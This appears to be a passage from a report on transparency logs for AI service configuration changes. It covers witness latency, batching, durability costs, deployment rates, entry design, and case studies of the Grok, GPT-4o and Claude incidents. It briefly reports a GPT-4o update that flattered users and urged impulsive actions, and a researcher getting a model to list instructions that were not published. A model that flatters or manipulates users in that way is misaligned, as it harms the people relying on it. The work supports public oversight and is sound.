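To finish a witnessed checkpoint, a log has to send it to other organisations and wait for their signatures. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, this normally takes one request per witness. The log sends the new checkpoint, the size of the last one the witness signed, and at most 63 hashes (about 2 kilobytes) to prove that it has only added entries. The witness checks the proof, saves the new checkpoint and returns a timestamped signature.

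A witness has to save a checkpoint before it answers, and it must not handle another request between checking the checkpoint and saving it. Otherwise, two overlapping requests could leave the smaller tree saved after the witness had signed the larger one. If the log's request gives the wrong size for the last checkpoint the witness signed, the witness refuses and returns the correct size. The log then has to try again, which takes a second round trip. This can happen when a witness saved the previous checkpoint but the log timed out before the answer arrived.

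Very frequent checkpoints used to make witnessing difficult for Sigstore, a project that logs software signatures. Its log signed a new checkpoint for almost every entry, so two witnesses rarely saw the same one. As a workaround, it published a special "stable" checkpoint every five minutes for witnesses to sign. In Blauzvern and Dahlberg (2024), in *Witnessing for high-traffic log*, the two developers discuss faster options:

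- The log picks a checkpoint every five to ten seconds and collects as many signatures as it can before publishing. Sigsum, another signature log, planned to do this. Dahlberg's reasoning was that a witness that hasn't answered by then is probably offline.
- The log publishes as soon as it has the minimum number of signatures that users require, and immediately starts on the next checkpoint. Dahlberg thought this could get close to one second.

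Dahlberg illustrated the faster option with a rule that requires signatures from three of ten witnesses. The log then waits only for the three fastest, and seven can be offline. However, a dishonest operator could show one tree to three witnesses and a different tree to three others, and get enough signatures for both. If the rule required six of ten, any two groups of six would have at least two witnesses in common, and an honest witness would refuse to sign the second tree, but the log would have to wait for the sixth-fastest answer. The protocol only partly resolves this problem, and suggests that monitors may need more signatures than ordinary users do.

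According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, its redesigned log takes a few seconds to respond because it batches requests, partly to allow for witnessing. The project considers the stronger security worth the delay and points out that someone who signs many files can submit them in parallel. Sigstore's log is probably a closer precedent for AI services than certificate logs are, since an engineer deploying a prompt edit can also wait a few seconds.

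If too few witnesses respond, Tessera times out after five seconds by default and publishes nothing. The log can still accept and integrate entries, but the public can't see them until the next successful checkpoint, which will cover them all. If the witnesses were unavailable for an hour, a log that normally publishes in seconds would have a merge delay of up to an hour. An operator can set Tessera to publish without the missing signatures, which keeps entries visible but removes the protection against a second tree. The developers intend this option only for the early days of witnessing and plan to disable or remove it.

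### Adding up the delay

Suppose a log closes a batch every B seconds and an entry arrives t seconds after the last batch closed. It waits B − t seconds. If every arrival time is equally likely, the average wait is B/2, and the longest is B. A monitor that checks the log every P seconds adds another wait of the same kind, P/2 on average. The average time from submission until somebody outside reads the entry is therefore

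B/2 + writing + signing + witnesses + P/2,

and for the longest time, B and P replace B/2 and P/2, along with the slowest values for the other parts.

The table applies this to two logs. The first has Sunlight's one-second batches and no witnesses, and I take its write time from Valsorda's figures. The second has ten-second batches and witnesses. I assume the witnesses usually take half a second and never more than Tessera's limit of five seconds, and that a monitor checks each log once a minute. All times are in seconds.

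| | 1-second batches, average | 1-second batches, longest | 10-second batches with witnesses, average | 10-second batches with witnesses, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the batch | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Writing and signing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Witnesses | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| **Total until publication** | **0.7** | **1.5** | **5.7** | **15.5** |
| Waiting for the monitor | 30.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
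| **Total until first sight** | **30.7** | **61.5** | **35.7** | **75.5** |

In the earlier example, the provider submitted its prompt edit at 10:20 and the log published it at 10:50. The log with witnesses would publish it at about 10:20:06. Since the prompt went live at 10:05, the exposure window would shrink from 45 minutes to a little over 15. Nearly all of that would come from the provider's delay in submitting the edit, so a faster log could shorten the window by at most six more seconds.

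The formula assumes that each batch is finished before the next is due. Suppose a log starts a batch every second, but its witnesses take five seconds and the log must finish one checkpoint before starting another. An entry that just misses a batch could wait 5.5 seconds for that batch to finish and another 5.5 for its own, or 11 seconds in all. Shortening the interval doesn't help much when the witnesses take longer than the interval.

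Tessera starts its 250-millisecond batch timer when the first entry arrives, so on a quiet log each entry waits the full 250 milliseconds rather than an average of half that. The separate ten-second checkpoint timer adds much more, five seconds on average, so a provider that wanted faster publication should shorten that timer first.

### The dispute over 50-millisecond batches

In June 2025, Pierre Barre posted *CT server benchmarks*, which compared the speed of three certificate logs, including Sunlight and his own CompactLog. He sent each log certificates for 60 seconds at a time, over 50, 1,000 and 3,000 simultaneous connections, and reported large differences. Andrew Ayer replied that the results were misleading. Sunlight's response time was always close to 1,000 milliseconds because it adds a batch once a second, and Barre had shortened CompactLog's batch interval from 500 to 50 milliseconds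 on the day he posted. Barre confirmed that his latency figures reflected 50-millisecond batches, but saw no reason to slow his software down if it could run safely at that speed.

Ayer found that CompactLog, when storing data on a local disk, did not call fsync, the operation that makes an operating system write data from memory to disk. He submitted a certificate, received a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), and immediately forced the machine to restart. CompactLog would not start again, and he found no trace of the certificate in its files. Barre answered that local storage was meant for testing, and that real deployments would use cloud storage, which itself makes the data durable. He agreed to say so more clearly in the documentation. Ayer's test is convincing for the setup he tried, but it doesn't show what CompactLog would have lost on cloud storage.

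Ayer also filled up the disk, and CompactLog stopped answering readers as well as submitters. Sunlight's readers would be unaffected because they fetch finished files. Ayer thought this difference mattered more than speed, since a certificate authority can submit to another log, but a monitor has to read every log.

The argument about cost turned on the number of storage operations, because cloud companies charge for each one. Ayer said that more frequent batches mean more writes. Barre said that CompactLog combines its writes, and published counts for a million certificates:

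| | CompactLog | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to storage | 12,847 | 287,364 |
| Reads for 1,000 complete downloads | 82,025 | 41,030,000 |

Barre's count of Sunlight's writes is surprisingly high. Valsorda's design estimate is eight writes a second for a log that receives 2,100 certificates a second. At that rate, a million certificates would take about eight minutes and fewer than 4,000 writes, roughly a seventy-fifth of Barre's count. Later versions may write more often, and a slower test would also raise the total, because Sunlight writes a checkpoint every second even when nothing has arrived. Barre offered to share his method, but nobody in the thread reconciled the numbers. He calculated reads by multiplying one download by 1,000, with no cache in front of the storage. Let's Encrypt suggests a cache as one way to serve the files, though Barre considered needing one a further drawback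 of the design.

Barre also reported that Sunlight slowed down after a few hundred thousand certificates and took 600 milliseconds per batch, so it couldn't have kept up with a 50-millisecond interval. A 600-millisecond batch would trigger the alert in Valsorda's design, which warns the operator at about 500 milliseconds, but it still fits within one second. McPherrin reported Valsorda's estimate that a complete Sunlight log on one server would cost about $10,000 a year.

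Barre, like MerkleMap, objected that Sunlight's design can't have a merge delay of zero. Aaron Gable asked why not, since Sunlight doesn't return an SCT until the entry has its place in the log, and Barre left the discussion without explaining. Gable seems to be right if merge delay ends when Sunlight publishes the checkpoint, because it uploads the checkpoint before it returns the SCT.

For an AI provider, using 50-millisecond batches instead of one-second batches would cut the average wait by 475 milliseconds, which is very little when a monitor checks the log once a minute. A log that writes one checkpoint per batch would make 1.7 million writes a day instead of 86,400. If storage costs $5 per million writes, that is about $3,200 a year instead of $160. A large AI company could easily afford either, but it would gain almost nothing from the extra spending.

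### The cost of making each record durable

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment that measured how much time a log of AI records saves by skipping fsync, the step Ayer complained about. Beshane built a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI, which checks each request to an AI system against a policy, records the decision, and returns a signed receipt. The receipt states whether the record was safely stored before the software answered.

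In buffered mode, the prototype hands the record to the operating system and answers immediately, so a power failure can still erase the record. It also has two synchronised modes. One waits until the operating system reports that the data has reached storage, and the other waits for both the data and all the file's metadata. Beshane tested the modes on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four simultaneous workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes, and repeated each test 20 times.

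| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered record | 141.9 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Synchronised, data only | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Synchronised, data and file details | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for storage made the software about 112 times slower. But much of the 16 milliseconds was spent in a queue, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The median time was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight, while throughput stayed near 243 requests a second. A configuration change with nothing queued ahead of it would therefore take about 4 milliseconds to store on this machine.

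Building the Merkle tree was much faster. The prototype later groups its stored records into this tree and signs the root, which took 97.0 milliseconds for 100,000 records, or about a microsecond per record. Checking one inclusion proof took 4 microseconds. These figures cover only work on one computer. The prototype has no witnesses and does not publish its checkpoints, so the experiment measures the writing and signing parts of the latency budget but not the time spent waiting for other people.

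Beshane also synchronised every record separately. If each write covered 100 records and took no longer, 243 writes a second would store 24,300 records, close to the buffered rate but without buffering's risk of losing records. Beshane did not test batching, and larger writes would probably take somewhat longer.

The prototype logs a decision for every request, a far heavier load than logging configuration changes. A service answering 1,000 requests a second would overwhelm the prototype's synchronised modes. But if the configuration changed once a minute, those modes could store a whole day of changes, one by one, in about six seconds.

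## How often do AI services change, and which changes need an entry?

Providers publish little about how often they change a live AI service. The available evidence ranges from a new chatbot prompt every few weeks to a new version of a coding tool almost every day. A log could easily record far more changes than that, but people would struggle to read them. An entry for each combination of components that goes live would be more useful than an entry for each edit.

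### How a change reaches users

Under continuous deployment, a company releases each change once it passes automated checks, instead of saving changes for a scheduled release. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, describe the process at a company with thousands of internal services. Meta has separate deployment systems for programs, configuration and mobile apps, so a new setting can go live without a new program. A change typically goes through these steps:

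1. Engineers test the change before they merge it.
2. An automated pipeline installs it on a pre-production version of the service, which receives a copy of real traffic. Simple services may skip this step.
3. The pipeline installs it on a few production machines or in one small region.
4. Monitoring software checks those machines, often by comparing their error rates and other measurements with those of unchanged machines.
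5. If the results look healthy, the pipeline expands the release. If they don't, most pipelines restore the previous version, and some pause and alert an engineer.

Many companies also use feature flags, which are switches that turn on part of a program for chosen users. A company can release a new feature weeks before turning it on, so the release date may be a poor guide to when behaviour changed.

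A prompt edit might reach 1% of users at 10:05, one region at 11:00 and everyone at 14:00. Its activation time would still be 10:05, and a rollback at 15:00 would be a further change.

### The missing rates

KL and colleagues say that Meta's services change daily, but they don't give a total. A 2018 survey, *An Empirical Study of Architecting for Continuous Delivery and Deployment*, found that 34 of 91 participants (37%) automatically deployed their applications to production at least once a day. That figure is out of date and covers practitioners at many kinds of organisation, so it doesn't show how often a large AI company deploys changes in 2026.

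AI companies announce new features, but counting announcements doesn't give the number of deployments. For early November 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps list new features under the 5th, 6th and 12th. Anthropic keeps separate records for its developer interface and for Claude Code, its coding assistant.

Claude Code's version numbers give a rough rate of change for one product. This Week in Claude's *Opus 4.8, dynamic workflows, and a $65B Series H* dates version 2.1.156 to May 29, 2026, and Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* first recorded version 2.1.335 on December 3. The number rose by 179 in 188 days, or nearly one a day. Anthropic may have skipped some numbers, and the count excludes server-only changes.

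Some of these releases also change prompts. Version 2.1.154, for example, made a shorter system prompt the default for some models. Because users download the program, outsiders can inspect each version, and marckrenn's *claude-code-changelog* tracks its prompts and feature flags from release to release. Outsiders can't inspect a prompt that stays on the provider's servers in this way.

Outsiders can test a service for changes by sending it questions, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that existing tests cost too much to run regularly, which left most model updates unmonitored. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper test and reports trying it on 131 services from 34 providers. The test uses inputs for which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either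 of two words, since a slight change to the model can noticeably alter how often it picks each one. Regular tests of this kind could give a minimum rate of change, because two changes between tests would look like one.

### What Anthropic and xAI publish

Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, and has promised to log changes to them. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, counted three entries each for the models Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and one each for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

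The institute labels these as numbers of updates, but they seem to include each model's original prompt. The software developer Simon Willison's history of the same pages, described in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026), shows only two updates to Opus 4. If the institute's numbers do include the original prompts, only four of its nine entries are changes to models already in use.

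For *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, Flavio read 29 published versions dating from July 2024 to July 2026, or about one every 25 days across all models. Many were the first prompt for a new model.

These pages cover only part of what Claude receives. According to *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, and it uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for other chats, and its prompt updates don't apply to the developer interface. The pages also leave out Claude Code, so they would not have shown the 100-word limit Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026.

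The descriptions of Claude's tools are missing too. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) got the model to list 23 tools with their instructions. He later asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations. Its reply included detailed rules that weren't in the published prompt, and attributed them to extra text that Anthropic adds when certain features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

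xAI publishes prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It started after the unauthorised prompt change of May 2025 and promised regular updates. By late 2025 the collection covered several Grok products and included text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers, so in that respect it covered more than Anthropic's pages did. The Future of Life Institute found no disclosure of system prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. OpenAI's instructions are not all secret, however, since Willison was able to quote the base instructions for its coding tool Codex in April 2026.

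### How soon the published prompts appear

Anthropic has been quick to publish the prompts of new models. It released Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, and Willison had compared the new prompt with the old one by April 18. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the launch of Fable 5.1 to September 1, and its prompt was online when Willison looked the next day. The actual delays may have been much shorter, because these dates show only when Willison checked.

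A launch is also the easiest case, since the company is preparing documentation anyway. Changes to a model already in use are harder to date. Haiku 4.5 has a second prompt dated January 18, 2026, but Anthropic supplied that date, and it doesn't establish when the prompt went live or when the page changed. Willison's software now checks the pages once a day, so it can date future publications to within about a day, but it can't determine when a prompt went live.

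xAI's record has been much less reliable. On July 8, 2025, Grok's bot on X began posting antisemitic replies. Two days later, Willison guessed that two lines in the published prompt were responsible. xAI then blamed different lines, including one that told the bot not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". As Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out, that line did not appear anywhere in the published history. The incomplete record had led a careful reader to the wrong text.

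Willison called xAI's manual updates "clearly not adequate for the job" and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. xAI published its next corrections within days. But a listing from September 2026 or later shows that its prompt collection last changed on November 18, 2025, although the company updated several other collections in September 2026. The public copy probably fell behind, since Grok's prompts seem unlikely to have stayed the same for almost ten months.

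Neither company's pages are a transparency log, so readers can't get an inclusion proof for a prompt. They also have to trust the company that the published prompt is the one in use. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan suggests that developers could plan for hardware-signed attestation, in which the serving hardware signs a statement that outsiders can use to check whether the live prompt matches the published one.

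### What should one entry cover?

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* offers a vocabulary for such entries. It proposes a record that companies would keep mainly for their own reviewers and auditors, with named types of event:

- `DeploymentStarted` and `DeploymentCompleted` mark the two ends of a release.
- `RolloutChanged` records a change in which users receive it.
- `ServingConfigChanged` records new prompts, retrieval settings, feature flags and similar settings.
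- `Approval` and `RiskWaiver` record decisions by people, such as permission to skip a standard check for a limited time.

`DeploymentStarted` is a safer trigger for a log entry than `DeploymentCompleted`. If a provider waited for `DeploymentCompleted` before logging a prompt edit, the pilot users at 10:05 would get the new prompt hours before the entry existed.

The proposal is to keep enough information to explain a change in behaviour, but not "every low-level knob". It is hard to know in advance which settings are minor. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports that changing only the attention backend, a piece of serving software that carries out one of the model's main calculations, changed the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Different wording doesn't necessarily make an answer worse, but an update to this software should probably get an entry. Output can also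 depend on which requests the hardware processes together. Nobody chooses that grouping from moment to moment, so it can't sensibly have its own entry.

To compare ways of defining an entry, suppose one product changes 200 times in a day. Eight of the changes are edits by engineers, who combine them into three bundles. A bundle is a complete set of components with exact versions, such as prompt 14, classifier 6 and serving program 2.3. The engineers deploy all three bundles but undo one after two hours. The other 192 changes come from eight classifier thresholds that adjust automatically every hour.

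| What gets an entry | Entries that day | What the log hides |
|---|---|---|
| Every edit, manual or automatic | 200 | Which manual edits were live together, and when |
| Every deployed bundle, without the thresholds | 4 | All the threshold adjustments |
| A daily snapshot | 1 | Anything that came and went between snapshots |
| Every deployed bundle, plus a rule for each threshold | 4, plus 8 when the rules are new | The exact threshold at a given moment |

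An entry for each bundle that goes live shows which edits reached users. With a log of every edit, readers would have to work this out themselves, because an edit may wait a week before it goes live, or never go live at all. Rollbacks need entries too, since restoring yesterday's bundle changes what users get today. If two versions run side by side, as Anthropic's do, each needs its own entry, with a note of which users or chats receive it.

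Bundling edits hides the reasons for each one. If three edits go live together, readers can't tell from the log which one made the chatbot ruder. Separate hashes for each component, as in Camargo's manifest, would at least narrow the search for the cause.

Snapshots take little effort but can miss short-lived changes. If a provider takes a snapshot every S hours, at times unrelated to its changes, the chance of missing a change that lasts d hours is 1 − d/S when d is less than S. A daily snapshot would miss the two-hour bundle 92% of the time. A provider that chose the time of each snapshot could miss the bundle on purpose.

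### Logging a rule for automatic values

Each automatic adjustment to a threshold would create a new bundle, so the provider could log a rule instead. Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1, and the service blocks requests that score at or above a threshold. The provider might log that the threshold can move between 0.65 and 0.80, and name the program that moves it. Changing the limits or the program would require a new entry, but moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.72 would not.

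The limits have to be narrow enough to be useful to readers. Suppose the limits are 0.65 and 0.80. If 1,000 requests in a day score at least 0.65 and 400 of those score at least 0.80, the service could block anywhere from 400 to 1,000 requests without a new entry. With limits of 0 and 1, it could block everything or almost nothing. To narrow the range of possibilities, the provider could publish the highest and lowest thresholds it used each hour. It could also publish a digest of the full series for an auditor to check later.

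According to Flavio, a safety check sometimes sends a request meant for Fable 5 to Opus 5 instead, and Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Each diversion applies an existing rule, so it isn't a configuration change. The log should contain the routing rule and the version of the safety check. But a user who wants to know which model answered needs a record attached to the answer.

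### Ten thousand entries a day

A provider with 50 products, each changing 200 times a day, would add 10,000 entries a day if it logged every change, or one every 8.6 seconds. Even the overloaded Aviator log could have merged a day's entries in under five minutes. If every entry contained a prompt as long as Opus 5's, which is about 3,200 words or 20 kilobytes, a day's entries would total only 200 megabytes.

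Reading them would be much harder. At one minute per entry, 10,000 entries would take 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people. If each product instead produced four bundle entries a day, one person could read all 200 in three hours and 20 minutes.

Software can help with this. Willison has a language model summarise each change to Claude's prompts, and tells it to skip routine differences such as new model names and rewordings that don't alter the meaning. He chose an OpenAI model because he worried that text in Claude's prompts might influence Claude's summary. But a model can't summarise the changes if the provider publishes hash-only entries, and it can mistake an important edit for a routine one.

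KL and colleagues found that engineers at Meta stopped investigating automated health checks that often failed for no good reason. Over a year, Meta cut the checks' false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting engineers test a revised check against 30 days of past data. A monitor could likewise test its filter on old log entries. A log filter's rates may differ from those of health checks, but at Meta's rates, 10,000 harmless entries a day would produce 1,210 false alarms before the improvement and 270 after it.

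Most service owners at Meta never changed the default check they started with. If people who read AI logs behave similarly, the default filter in the standard monitoring software will determine what most of them notice. The provider shouldn't alone write that filter or label changes as minor, because it could then hide an embarrassing change among thousands of routine ones.

Readers also need consistent names to find the entries that affect them. When Anthropic moved its prompts from a single page to a page per model, Willison rebuilt the history as separate files for each model and model family. The audit-trail proposal gives every event a model identifier and a deployment identifier, and links it by hash to the previous event. In a log shared by 50 products, though, the previous event will usually concern a different product, so each bundle entry should also name the bundle it replaces.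 A customer can then follow one product's history without reading the entries for the other 49.

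## How much unlogged behaviour reaches users during a delay?

A service that sends 1,000 responses a second sends 86.4 million in 24 hours, 60,000 in a minute and 1,000 in a second. If a configuration change reaches every user at once, that is how many responses go out before its entry appears. The general formula is

responses before the entry = r × D,

where r is the number of responses a second and D is the delay in seconds from activation to publication, which is the exposure window.

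A thousand responses a second is a low rate for a big chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. Even one response per person per week would have averaged 827 a second.

### When a change arrives gradually

Providers often release a change to a few users first, so fewer responses go out early in the delay. Suppose the share of traffic on the new version rises steadily from zero to 100% over a rollout time R. After D seconds the share has reached D/R, and its average so far is half of that. As long as D is no longer than R, the count is

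r × D × D/(2R) = r × D² / (2R).

One minute into a four-hour rollout, 0.42% of traffic is on the new version. The average over that minute is 0.21%, or 125 of the 60,000 responses. During the rollout, the count grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts the count to a quarter. If the delay D is longer than the rollout R, the count is r × (D − R/2), where r is the response rate. A four-hour rollout therefore reduces the count by only two hours' worth of responses compared with an instant release.

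| Delay | Change reaches everyone at once | Change spreads over four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 minute | 60,000 | 125 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 million | 450,000 |
| 24 hours | 86.4 million | 79.2 million |

Real rollouts usually go in steps. In the earlier example, a prompt edit reached 1% of users at 10:05, one region at 11:00 and everyone at 14:00. At 1,000 responses a second, 600 would go out under the new prompt in the first minute, nearly five times as many as in the steady rollout. A 45-minute exposure window would let through 27,000 such responses, and a 24-hour delay would let through about 73 million if the region had 10% of the traffic.

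### What the count leaves out

The model treats all responses as equally harmful, which is its biggest weakness. Suppose one edit makes every answer slightly wordier, and another weakens a safety classifier so that one response in a million gives dangerous instructions. During a 24-hour delay, the first edit affects 86.4 million responses and the second produces about 86 dangerous ones, but the second is probably much worse. A one-minute delay would reduce the expected number of dangerous responses before the log entry to 0.06.

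Harm also depends on who is using the service, since a flattering tone that is a minor annoyance to one user could be dangerous to another. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, at a time when many people were asking it for deeply personal advice.

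Many changes affect only part of the traffic, so the count has to be multiplied by that share. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports a routing error that affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. At 1,000 requests a second, that would be 576,000 affected requests in that hour.

The count also doesn't show how many responses a faster log would prevent, because somebody still has to read the entry and get the provider to reverse the change. Publishing an hour sooner can bring the reversal forward by at most an hour, and makes no difference if the provider would have found the problem just as quickly on its own.

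### How many changes are missing at once

The average number of changes that have gone live but are not yet in the log is the number of changes a day multiplied by the delay in days. At 20 changes a day, a 24-hour delay leaves about 20 unlogged. If each change replaces the one before, one of those 20 is live and the other 19 have already been replaced. A one-minute delay leaves an average of 20/1,440, or about 0.014, because the log is one change behind for about 20 minutes a day and up to date the rest of the time.

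A one-day delay in the log matters less for something that rarely changes. If changes come at random times, averaging n a day, the chance that none has happened in the last 24 hours is e^−n. For a coding tool with one release a day, a log that runs a day late would describe the version in use 37% of the time. For a prompt that changes every 25 days on average, the figure is 96%, and for something that changes 20 times a day, it is about two in a billion.

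### Changes that end before their entries appear

Suppose an engineer loosens a classifier at 9:00 on Monday and restores it at 9:40. At 1,000 responses a second, the service sends 2.4 million responses in that time. An event log with a 24-hour delay would publish one entry at 9:00 on Tuesday and another at 9:40. Readers would learn about the change too late to do anything about it, but they would know what it was and how long it lasted.

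A daily snapshot taken at a random time would catch the same change with a probability of 40/1,440, or about 3%. A log of events could also miss it if the provider submitted only the difference between the morning's configuration and the evening's, because the two classifier edits would cancel out and leave nothing to submit. A rule that allows a long delay should therefore require an entry for every change, including those the provider has already reversed.

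With a one-day delay, a change that lasts less than a day is over before it appears in the log. A longer change goes unlogged for its first day. The table applies this to eight changes and faults from 2025 and 2026. Most of the dates come from the companies' own accounts.

| Change or fault | Start | Noticed | Reversed or fixed | Explained | Share of its duration that a one-day delay would hide |
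|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok prompt, 2025 | May 14 | Same day, by users | Apparently the same day | Late on May 15 | 100% |
| Grok code update, 2025 | July 7 | July 8 | July 8, after 16 hours | Late on July 11 | 100% |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | April 24 | Clear by April 27 | April 28–29 | In full on May 2 | About 20% |
| Opus 4.1 serving software, 2025 | August 25 | By August 28 | August 28 | By August 30 | 42% |
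| Sonnet 4 bug, 2025 | August 5 | Investigation opened in early September | September 4 | September 9 and 17 | 3% |
| Claude Code reasoning effort, 2026 | March 4 | Soon afterwards, by users | April 7 | At launch and on April 23 | 3% |
| Claude Code memory bug, 2026 | March 26 | Date not given | April 10 | April 23 | 7% |
| Claude Code length limit, 2026 | April 16 | By April 20 | April 20 | April 23 | 25% |

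None of these services had a transparency log, so we can only infer what one would have changed.

### Two cases where a fast entry could have raised the alarm

The May 2025 change to xAI's Grok bot is the best case for a fast log, because the new instruction would probably have looked wrong to anyone who read it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of "white genocide" claims about South Africa. xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, but did not say when it was reversed. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the behaviour lasted a few hours that day.

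Platformer recounts that somebody then deleted many of the replies and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), which quotes the company's eventual statement, has a timestamp equivalent to 9:50 p.m. on Thursday in California, so the statement came less than 43 hours after the change.

With a delay of a second or a minute, the entry would have appeared before dawn, and a monitor that flagged new political instructions could have sent an alert at once. The difference between those two delays would hardly have mattered, since somebody at xAI still had to respond. With a one-day delay, the entry would have appeared at 3:15 a.m. on Thursday, too late to prevent any of the replies but still up to 18 hours before xAI's explanation. The entry could also have included the exact wording of the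 instruction, which, as VentureBeat pointed out, xAI had not released. This assumes that the deployment system created the entry automatically, since whoever bypassed xAI's review process was unlikely to log the change voluntarily.

In the July 2025 incident, the trouble came through the code. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 added outdated instructions to what the bot received. The company noticed bad replies the next morning and disabled the bot 16 hours after the update, at about 3 p.m. (In May, xAI had promised a team that would respond to problems with Grok's answers around the clock.)

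A log of prompt edits alone could have missed this change. If each entry had included the full text of the instructions the model received, a monitor could have read the outdated lines at 11:01 p.m., hours before xAI noticed their effects. The monitor might not have known which lines mattered, since xAI had to run experiments to find out. With a one-day delay, the entry would have appeared eight hours after the shutdown, still early enough to help Willison, who was guessing at the wrong lines as late as July 10.

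### Changes that looked harmless at first

A fast log entry for the GPT-4o update would probably not have alarmed anyone. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. The entry could have recorded a new model version, but OpenAI knew far more than that and still approved the launch. Its evaluations generally looked good and users in a small test seemed to like the model, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

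A log entry would have become useful once people started complaining about the model's tone. OpenAI expected the effect of the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it, and its release notes gave too little information. An entry published a day late, on Friday, would still have told puzzled users that the model had changed before OpenAI concluded on Sunday that something was wrong.

A day's delay would have caused more confusion after that. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a 24-hour return to the previous model. The log would not have shown the new prompt until late on Monday, so anyone who tested ChatGPT that morning to document the problem would have been using a patched service without knowing it. On Tuesday, free users had the old model back while paying users were still waiting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls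 back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Two people comparing answers that day might have been using different models.

(Strictly, the first entry should have come before April 24, because OpenAI had already tried the new model on a small number of users. It doesn't give the date of that test.)

Entries can also help when the model's name stays the same. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes Anthropic's notice about a faulty update to its serving software, which gave some users of Opus 4.1 malformed or less intelligent answers for 56.5 hours. Willison notes that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, and that Anthropic says it doesn't change a model's weights without changing the version number. A developer who checked the version would therefore have seen no change. With a one-day delay, a log entry for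 the update would have been public for the last 32.5 of those hours.

The 2026 problems with Claude Code lasted longer, so a one-day delay in logging would have made even less difference. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. From March 26 to April 7, the lower reasoning effort and the memory bug were both live and affected different parts of the traffic. Dated log entries would have let outsiders compare specific changes with their own experience. But an entry for the reasoning change would have added little, because Anthropic had explained that change in a message inside the product when it introduced it.

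### Faults that no entry would have revealed

The memory bug in Claude Code kept discarding the assistant's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had intended to clear it only once, and a log entry would have described only that intended change. The bug got past human and automated reviewers and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce.

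Outsiders might have found the bug if they could have read the code. When Anthropic later gave the faulty change and the relevant code to Opus 4.7, the model found it, although Opus 4.6 did not. Outsiders could not have tried this with a log entry that contained only a hash.

Some of Anthropic's faults in 2025 would have been harder still to find in a log. InfoQ lists a misconfiguration of some servers, the routing error, and a dormant bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A log entry could have named the compiler version correctly, and readers still wouldn't have known it was faulty. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long, and no reporting deadline could have made it disclose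 faults it didn't know about.

Even so, a log might have helped narrow down the cause. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status notices, dates the Sonnet 4 bug from August 5 to September 4 and says its impact increased from August 29. If a deployment caused that increase, a log entry from August 29 would have been an obvious place to start looking.

A service's behaviour can change even when its configuration does not. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up a viral joke that it was called "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had adjusted the prompts in response and shared the details on GitHub. The log could have recorded that correction but not the joke's spread across the web, which was not a configuration change.

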